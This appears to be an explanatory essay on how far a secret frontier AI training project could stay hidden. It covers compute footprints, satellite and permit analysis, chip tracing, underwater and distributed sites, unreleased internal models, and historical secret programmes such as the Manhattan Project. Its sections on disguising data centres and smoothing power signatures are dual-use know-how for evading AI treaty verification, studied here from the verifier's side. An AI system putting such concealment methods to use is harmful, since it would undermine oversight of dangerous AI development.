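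Much of the disagreement is about how much more likely a person with ties to China is to become an informant, which nobody knows. Suppose 80 of the imagined project's 200 staff have such ties, and that one in 100 of them is an informant, compared with one in 400 of the others. The chance that the project has at least one informant is then 67%. If the project replaced all 80 with people from the lower-risk group, the chance would fall to 39%, but it would dismiss an average of 99 innocent people for every informant and still face a substantial risk of having its methods stolen. The improvement would probably be smaller than this, because Beijing could concentrate on recruiting the people who remained.

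Checking each person's circumstances is fairer than judging by ancestry, and probably more useful. A researcher whose brother has just lost his job in Shanghai after a visit from the security services needs to be able to tell her employer without losing her own job. If she expects the company to treat her as a suspect, she has a reason to stay silent, which helps the officer threatening her family.

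## Signs visible from outside without any break-in

Even if nobody in the imagined project talks to a stranger and nobody gets into its computers, Tomas still needs electricity for the data center, and the heat it produces has to leave the building. Somebody has to sell the project its chips and provide the money, and the researchers it hires disappear from their previous workplaces. These visible signs are the project's footprint. Outsiders can study many of them lawfully, and a foreign intelligence service can do so without risking an agent.

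### The size of a training run

Suppose training the project's model takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 25 times as many as outsiders estimate for GPT-4. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the project would need about 145,000 chips.

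Each chip, with its share of the server and the network, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the computing equipment needs 203 megawatts. With cooling and other overheads, a whole site needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps AI data centers. This site would therefore need 264 megawatts, enough for about 260,000 American homes. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the buildings, so the site would cost about $7.7 billion.

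Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Google data center of similar size in Nebraska. The table compares it with the large run and a run a hundred times smaller.

| | Large run | Small run | Google's Omaha site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | |
| Chips | 145,000 H100s | 1,450 H100s | Equivalent to 199,000 H100s |
| Power for computing | 203 MW | 2 MW | 237 MW |
| Cost of the site | $7.7 billion | $77 million | $9.0 billion |

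The large run would require a firm that claims to write logistics software to build something close to one of Google's AI data centers. The small run would fit in an ordinary industrial building and use about as much electricity as a large hospital. It would be only a quarter of the size that outsiders estimate for GPT-4's training run, so it would produce a leading model only if the project had much better methods than everyone else.

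The project can also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the large run would take four years, and competitors would probably have overtaken the project by then. The small run would take a year on 400 chips.

### What satellites and permits show

Epoch AI usually hears about a data center from the news, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database, and then studies it in satellite images and any permits it can find. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

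From above, a data center can look like a warehouse. Epoch's researchers recognise it by a combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units also show how much power the computers use, because nearly all of that power becomes heat. At one building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using their model, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

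The model is usually less accurate than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so it may do worse on a new site. They think four out of five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the large run's 203 megawatts, that means an estimate between about 145 and 284 megawatts. Misidentifying a machine can cause a much larger error. The researchers first put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

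Cooling the large run would take seven to nine towers like those in Omaha. In a good commercial satellite image, each fan would be about 18 pixels wide. The project would also leave a paper trail, because American authorities normally require an air quality permit for diesel generators, which pollute. Backup power for the whole site would take nearly 90 three-megawatt generators, and a permit application for that many would be unusual for a logistics company.

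Unusual buildings don't necessarily prevent such an analysis. Meta's Prometheus combines weatherproof tents, rented space and the company's normal data center buildings. Epoch estimated its power at 691 megawatts from land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of its cooling equipment, according to beSpacific's repost of a press report, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch has also analyzed a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, although fewer permits are public in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

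In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch concentrates on large sites, has covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and generally starts from published information. An intelligence service has its own satellites and can examine a region without waiting for a news report. Private companies also sell this kind of information. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to businesses.

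### Chips and money

The large run's servers and networks would cost about $5.3 billion, and only a few companies could supply them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments use customs data to track the important parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' documents could reveal hidden sites, because a data center needs many specialised components besides chips. Both works are about checking compliance with treaties, but an intelligence service with access to a supplier's order book could use the same information without a treaty.

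Most AI chips have a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the others to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. That is enough for nearly seven runs of the large size, but only if one project had collected them all. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is.

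A buyer can hide behind other companies for some time. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before the American government found out, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Chinese firms may also buy through subsidiaries abroad. The American think tank FDD (2026) notes that orders to Southeast Asia have surged, but that nobody knows exactly how many of the chips have gone to Chinese firms this way. An analyst can therefore see that a region is buying far more chips without learning who will use them.

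Large organisations find it hard to buy things quietly. China's military has published thousands of AI-related procurement documents in the past three years, and ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses them to argue that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. In May 2026 it became public that the American government had approved a secret $9 billion package, about what the Omaha site cost, to buy AI chips and infrastructure for its intelligence agencies. The source, OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), is a partly AI-generated news summary, so its details need caution.

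Public signs are useful only if somebody pays attention to them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, many Western investors seemed astonished. But DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent about $180 million on two data centers. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had as many chips. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had discussed his growing stock of chips in interviews in 2023.

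### Researchers who go quiet

The imagined project's hiring could also give it away. If it poses as a logistics company but advertises for specialists in InfiniBand, a type of network that connects AI chips, the advertisement will puzzle engineers who read it. Even if the project recruits privately, its researchers will stop giving talks and publishing papers. A Soviet physicist inferred the existence of the American atomic bomb project from the same kind of silence.

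One researcher who stops publishing is little evidence of a secret project. Suppose that 20,000 people regularly publish on AI and that 5% of them stop each year because they become managers, leave the field or join a company that keeps its work private. That is about 1,000 people in a normal year, so 40 more who stop because they joined the project won't stand out.

Researchers who stop publishing because they have joined a secret project are easier to find if they used to work together. Suppose ten people often write papers together, and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping in a given year. The chance that at least five stop in the same year is about one in 16,000. Among 2,000 such groups, this would happen by coincidence about once in eight years. A spy who finds a group where it has happened has a good reason to ask where the members went. Their specialities might give him a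 rough idea of the project's methods.

These numbers are invented, and real researchers don't leave independently of one another. Companies sometimes hire a whole team, so the spy would get many more false alarms than calculated. He can dismiss most of them by looking up the new employer. For example, he can ignore five language model specialists who have all gone to OpenAI, but not five who say they write logistics software.

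The project could ask its researchers to keep attending conferences and to publish on subjects that no longer matter to it. That would take up their time and bring them back into the conversations through which methods leak.

### How small a hidden site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten, who study how to verify AI treaties, estimate that a data center whose owner isn't trying to hide it becomes too small to find below roughly 10,000 H100s, or about ten megawatts. They rely on a test by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who used software to look for data centers in satellite images. The software recognised every data center above ten megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to show exactly where the limit is, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

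The limit makes sense because of the cooling equipment. At ten megawatts, a data center normally has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, the owner can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with an ordinary air conditioning unit. The small run, with 1,450 chips, would be well below the limit.

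Electricity records have similar limits. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. A load of 100 kilowatts is even less distinctive, since millions of commercial customers use about that much.

Infrared satellites can search for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this feasible within a year. It also warns that ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so a heat signal would be a reason to investigate a site but would not prove what the site is for.

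Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out the existence of a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were trying to hide it, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. The large run is somewhat above this range.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has estimated how much a state could hide from an inspection regime. In its scenario *Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and inspect each other's data centers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The blog's author wrote some of the scenario, so he isn't an independent judge of it.

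A reader's comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate in more detail. If China competently tried to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group is 80% confident in this range but says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

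Hiding 1% of the world's chips would be a large achievement, because the large run needs only 0.7% of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. The 98.5% figure is the share of chips that the two countries would find, and doesn't directly measure the chance of catching a particular project. Without an agreement there would be no inspectors, so a state could probably hide more. But suspicion is enough for an intelligence service to justify sending a spy or hacking a supplier.

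### Disguised, buried and scattered sites

A project that can't make its data center small could disguise it as something else. A cryptocurrency mine is a plausible disguise because it also contains rows of noisy machines and uses power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average is 75 megawatts and some mines reach 500, so the large run's 264 would not stand out. An old smelter could also serve as a disguise, and it would already have the power connection. These disguises would fool a satellite analyst or a passing journalist, but not the company that sold the chips.

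Moving the site under water would hide it better once it was running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It finds that submarine cables could easily deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts needed and that the sea would provide good cooling. A satellite would be unlikely to detect the heat except in calm, shallow water.

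Repairs would be much harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, the large run would have one about every 20 minutes. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by cleaning a fibre or reseating a connector. They couldn't do this in a sealed capsule on the seabed, so it would need many spare chips and connections. Even on land, a hidden site of this size would need shifts of technicians. Satellites could see their cars, and spies could recruit them.

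Building the underwater site would attract the most attention. It would need steel pressure vessels, which come from a few large shipyards, and cable-laying ships. There are only about 60 of these ships in the world, and outsiders can track most of them through their radio transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to build underground or to disguise a site as ordinary industry, though they analyzed only the underwater option in detail.

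An underground site hides the building from satellites, but its owner still has to bring in electricity, remove the excavated rock and get rid of 264 megawatts of heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. Construction can also reveal the site after the work ends, because satellite companies keep their old images. A spy who becomes suspicious in 2028 can look at what was happening there in 2026.

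The project could instead split the large run among 145 small sites, each with 1,000 chips and cooling that looks like a hospital's. But every site needs a lease, a power connection, a fast network link and staff. If each site had a 1% chance of being noticed by a hostile intelligence service, the chance that at least one was noticed would be 77%. Finding one site would not necessarily expose the others, though its network traffic might lead to them.

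Scattering the chips also slows the training, because they have to exchange results constantly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. If leading scale means 5 × 10²⁶ operations, that is a tenth of the small run. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI, says it is highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That judgment assumes that governments would be looking for violations, and would be looking harder than anyone does today.

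Concealment gets easier as chips and algorithms improve. Google's Omaha site now uses 237 megawatts to provide the computing power of 199,000 H100s. With newer chips, Epoch AI expects it to provide the computing power of 904,000 H100s with 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, the large run would need about 63 megawatts for computing. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, the large run would shrink to the size of the small one in a little over four years.

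Leading developers would meanwhile use the same improvements to train better models on more chips. The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. A state will therefore find it increasingly easy to hide the training of a model as good as today's, but may not find it easier to overtake the leaders in secret. As giant sites multiply, a 200-megawatt site will also attract less attention.

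### A secret run in a known data center

A company that already owns a large data center can hide what it computes there without hiding the building. An outsider who sees Google's Omaha site can estimate how many operations its chips could do in 100 days, but cannot tell whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or sorting videos. Epoch lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a possible user of the site but marks this as speculative. AI companies' arrangements to rent computing power from cloud companies are often secret too.

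A large training run could use a third of the computing power of a 600-megawatt site. It would need no new building or substation, and the chip purchases would look like part of the company's normal business. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking that a declared data center has no hidden rooms, and other treaty proposals would have inspectors monitor the chips' work. An outsider without access to the building can observe little except its power use. Training can make thousands of chips pause and resume together, so a grid operator with precise measurements might recognize the pattern, but the owner can smooth it out with batteries or other computing work. A policy of deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening their data centers has the same difficulty, because the threatening state can see a data center but not what its chips are being used for.

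The imagined project could rent a site like this instead of building one. Renting 145,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $700 million, compared with $7.7 billion for building a data center. The project would then have no cooling towers or generators of its own. But the salespeople, technicians and accountants at the cloud company who handled the order would know that a logistics firm had rented one of the largest clusters in the world.

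Hiding a run inside a known data center therefore suits an established AI developer best. Everybody already knows that such a company trains models, so it only has to hide its progress.

### Models that only their developers can use

Leading developers already conceal some of their progress for months at a time. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that the best-known models all spent months inside their companies before release. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, which it did not plan to release for months, that could perform at gold medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

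Safety testing is one reason for the delay, and Delaney and Acharya expect competition to become another. A company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors, and the most capable models may never reach the public. Google's engineers were already using a coding assistant that the company had trained on its own data and kept for internal use.

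Anyone who judges a developer by its public products will therefore underestimate its capabilities. Delaney and Acharya cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of the software tasks models can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a developer that released every model seven months late would have an internal model that could complete tasks twice as long as its public model could. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. With the same seven-month delay, the internal model could then complete tasks more than three times as long.

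Developers often announce the existence of such models themselves. OpenAI publicised its mathematics result in July 2025, since investors and recruits have to know about a success to be impressed by it. In other cases the news came from inside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that Meta was developing a text model code-named Avocado, which its executives had discussed with staff.

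Other models became known through carelessness. In July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Delaney and Acharya. Such access can let a stranger test a model without obtaining its weights. In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model. The draft exposed the model's existence and the company's view of its abilities, but not the weights. In 2026 the actions of unreleased models on outside computer systems also revealed that those models existed.

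Some developers let the public try a model before they admit that it is theirs. They list it under an invented name on a public website, where people use it and compare it with other models. In April 2025 a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In March 2026 the same service listed a model called Hunter Alpha. For about a week, anyone could measure how good it was, but many programmers thought it was DeepSeek's next model until the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi said that the model was its own.

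## How long large secret programmes have stayed secret

Xiaomi hid its connection with Hunter Alpha for about a week. Governments have kept much larger programmes secret from the press for years, though not always from the rivals that worried them most. The best-documented example is the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

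Security officers kept the Manhattan Project secret from Germany and Japan. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, describes how Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but most of its spies were soon arrested. German physicists heard rumours of a bomb project but learned nothing more.

The Soviet Union, an American ally for most of the war, did far better. In September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, it first heard that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb. The information probably came from John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, though in 1993 he denied being the source.

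### A silence in the journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out that there was a secret project without help from spies. In 1940 he had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. In early 1942 he looked for foreign responses and found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, as The New York Review of Books recounts, and wrote to Stalin in April.

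American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on nuclear fission, mainly to keep their results from Germany. This protected their methods, but an attentive reader could tell from the missing papers that the project existed.

Neither the letter nor the spies' reports had much effect at first. By October 1941 Moscow had a British report concluding that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and that Britain could build one in two or three years. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says nobody acted on it because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrenti Beria, who controlled Soviet intelligence, suspected that his British spies' material was too good to be true.

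Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, saw the British report that autumn and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. But in September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading with Beria for more support, and the following May he and Beria asked for only another 400 staff. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. He had known for years that the American project existed, but he seems to have needed proof that it had succeeded before he would race to build a bomb.

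### The spies at Los Alamos

In late 1941, Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, offered to spy for the Soviet Union while working on British atomic research. In 1944 he joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Americans were designing atomic bombs.

The simplest atomic bomb design fires one piece of uranium into another to start a chain reaction. Fuchs told the Soviets that plutonium was unsuitable for this design, because too many of its atoms split by themselves and would start the reaction early. Los Alamos had therefore turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Soviet scientists couldn't have found the problem themselves at the time, because they had no plutonium to test.

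Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached Soviet intelligence in late 1944 and also described implosion. With two sources, Moscow could be more confident that the design wasn't an American trick. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on what he knew through his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three spies knew about the other two. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) describes Oscar Seborer, who worked on the bomb's firing circuits. Historians didn't confirm until 2019 that he too had been a spy.

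In 1943 American security officers discovered that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley, and the army drafted some of these physicists to post them elsewhere. But Fuchs and Hall had volunteered to spy, so there was no approach to detect. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. He had also been anxious to hide the project's enormous budget from Congress. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, after he had become president and more than three years after Stalin learned of it.

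### How much time the spies saved

Soviet spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

OSTI estimates that espionage brought this test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which suggests a saving of two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that the material spared them much uncertainty. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so the spies probably did save time, but all of these figures are historians' judgements about what would have happened without them.

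Plans alone could not produce a bomb. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

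Stolen methods can also be wrong. Fuchs gave the Soviets early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes how Soviet scientists pursued a similar, unworkable design until early 1954. The Americans had found a better one in 1951. A spy who copies an AI project's notes before its researchers have tested their ideas could likewise lead his own side to waste chips on methods that don't work.

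### How Venona exposed the spies

Soviet officials in the United States sent their spies' reports to Moscow in encrypted telegrams. A clerk used a codebook to turn each word into a number, then added random digits from a sheet called a one-time pad. The receiver had the same sheet and subtracted the digits. Nobody can break this encryption if the clerks use each sheet only once, but in early 1942 the Soviet manufacturer printed thousands of sheets twice.

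Suppose two clerks encrypt code numbers by adding the same random digits, 7355, one digit at a time without carrying, so 8 plus 3 gives 1. The first clerk turns 4821 into 1176, and the second turns 3960 into 0215. A codebreaker who subtracts the second result from the first without borrowing gets 1961, which is also the difference between 4821 and 3960, because the random digits cancel out. If she guesses that one of the original numbers stands for a common word, she can calculate the other and see whether it makes sense.

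The American army began studying the telegrams in 1943, in a programme later called Venona. By 1949 the telegrams pointed to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His confession led the FBI to his courier, then to Greenglass, and then to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. The telegrams also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing under questioning. The government did not want to reveal Venona in court, so it did not prosecute him.

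Venona remained secret from the public until 1995, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Soviet Union, its main target, had learned about it in the 1940s, more than 45 years earlier, from William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, and from the British intelligence officer Kim Philby.

### Why the Americans published the Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the American government released a detailed account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the science and the scale of the work but left out the most sensitive engineering, including implosion.

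Groves cared intensely about secrecy, but he supported publication. Journalists were already investigating, and tens of thousands of former employees were about to go home and talk. An official report would show them what they were allowed to discuss, so that everything else could remain secret. Its supporters also thought that the Soviet Union would discover most of the contents anyway and that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon.

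Groves believed the technical details were the most valuable secrets. His critics thought a general outline would help the Soviets more, because it would show them which approaches were worth trying. Gordin thinks the critics were mostly right. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers, while the spies' documents filled some of the gaps. Neither Groves nor his critics knew how much information the Soviets already had.

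AI developers face a similar choice when they announce a model but withhold its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems at length before answering, but the company did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. But the announcement of o1 was enough to show every competitor that the approach worked.

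### Programmes that stayed secret for longer

The Soviet bomb project hid its progress much better than the American one did. The United States assumed the Soviet project existed, but American estimates of when it would succeed varied widely. Holloway thinks the 1949 test might have remained secret if the Americans had not recently built a system to detect distant nuclear explosions. The Americans also had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in August 1953.

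Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organisation, kept its true purpose secret for about 15 years. The Soviet Union set it up soon after signing a 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Officially it made vaccines and other medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like a vaccine factory.

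In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that was part of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Western intelligence services suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they did not understand how large and advanced the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

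A few mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ kept an important method secret for even longer. In 1970 James Ellis showed that two people could exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key, an idea now called public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. The following year Malcolm Williamson found the method that Ines's and Tomas's phones use to agree on a key. Diffie and Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976, and other American researchers announced Cocks's in 1977, without knowing that GCHQ had already found them.

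GCHQ made its work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It had kept the work secret for 27 years, but any advantage over outsiders lasted seven years at most. The Soviet Union may have known earlier, because Geoffrey Prime, a linguist at GCHQ, spied for it from 1968 to 1977. There is no public evidence that he passed on this method.

| Programme | What it hid | From its main rival | From the public |
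|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Existence | All of the war (Germany); not at all (Soviet Union) | About 3 years |
| Manhattan Project | The idea of implosion | Less than 2 years | About 8 years |
| Soviet bomb | Progress towards a first test | About 4 years after Hiroshima | About 4 years after Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat | True purpose and scale | About 15 years | Nearly 20 years |
| GCHQ | Public-key methods | Unknown | 6 years until others published the idea |
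| Venona | Existence | At most 6 years | 52 years |

None of these programmes had a secret quite like model weights.

Size doesn't explain these differences well. German and Soviet spies faced the same Manhattan Project, but only the Soviets had sympathisers inside it. Britain and the United States, meanwhile, had no agents in Moscow during the war. Visible buildings were less revealing when they had an innocent explanation, as Biopreparat's did. Western governments may also have looked less hard because the United States had abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969 and doubted that such weapons had military value.

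A well-known AI developer is in a position more like Los Alamos's than Biopreparat's. Several foreign intelligence services have reason to look for its secrets, and many of its employees have friends at rival companies.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings.

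In his model, each of *N* people has a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats this number as the yearly rate of exposure. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

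Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was the NSA's PRISM programme, which he said had lasted six years. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as participants and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time Snowden spoke out. This gives a *p* of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure. The third case, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, gave a figure 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest of the three to give the conspirators every advantage.

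For 1,000 people, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0041. Over ten years this comes to 0.041, which the formula converts to a 4% chance of exposure. To keep the chance below 5% for a century, a project could have no more than 125 members.

The paper contained a mistake. A reader calling themselves nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that when Grimes let the number of conspirators shrink, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell. That chance can't fall, because the public can't unlearn a secret. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula by adding up the changing rate over time. The results for groups of constant size, including the 4%, did not change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula with the same estimate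 of *p*.

The estimate of *p* is a bigger problem. Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could derive a general value from three such different cases. Grimes acknowledged that using only exposed conspiracies might make *p* too high, since successfully kept secrets can't appear in his data. But he also counted thousands of employees who probably knew nothing, which makes *p* too low. The formula also caps the yearly rate at 1, so even if a million people were certain to talk, it would give only a 63% chance of exposure after one year.

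For a secret AI project, the model's most important limitation is that it measures only public exposure. Applied to 129,000 people for three years, Grimes's rate gives the Manhattan Project a 71% chance of becoming public before Hiroshima. It did not become public, partly because newspapers accepted wartime censorship and most employees did not know what they were building. Yet the Soviet Union had known about it all along and, like any intelligence service that steals a secret, had every reason to keep it.

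### The same formula with real spies

The number of known Manhattan Project spies gives a rough estimate of the chance of theft. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer worked at Los Alamos. OSTI names two more scientists, who worked on the allied project in Canada, and lists four more sources by code name. Ten spies among 129,000 people over three years gives a *p* of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per person per year, about six times Grimes's figure.

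That still includes construction workers and cooks who knew little that was secret. The four spies at Los Alamos are a better guide to what can happen among people who understand the work. If the laboratory had an average of 2,000 staff over two and a half years, *p* was 8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 200 times Grimes's figure.

| Source of the rate | *p* per person per year | 1,000 people, 10 years | 200 people, 5 years |
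|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's lowest estimate | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% | 0.4% |
| All known Manhattan Project spies | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 23% | 2.5% |
| Grimes's highest estimate | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 89% | 21% |
| Known spies at Los Alamos | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | Over 99% | 52% |

At the Los Alamos rate, a project the size of the imagined one (last column) would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one spy in five years.

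These rates may be too low, because Seborer's case suggests that other spies may still be unknown. But the Manhattan Project is famous for its spies, and a typical secret project may have had fewer. The rate also depends on which country is recruiting. The same 129,000 people included no known German spies, so the same calculation for Germany would have given a *p* of zero.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

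Groves had powers over his staff that no AI company has. At Los Alamos, employees and their families lived behind fences, and censors read their mail. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that he expected top engineers to join a startup if the government told them to live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, replied that the strictest rules only need to apply to the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models. This could protect the weights, but people living ordinary lives would still know most of the project's methods.

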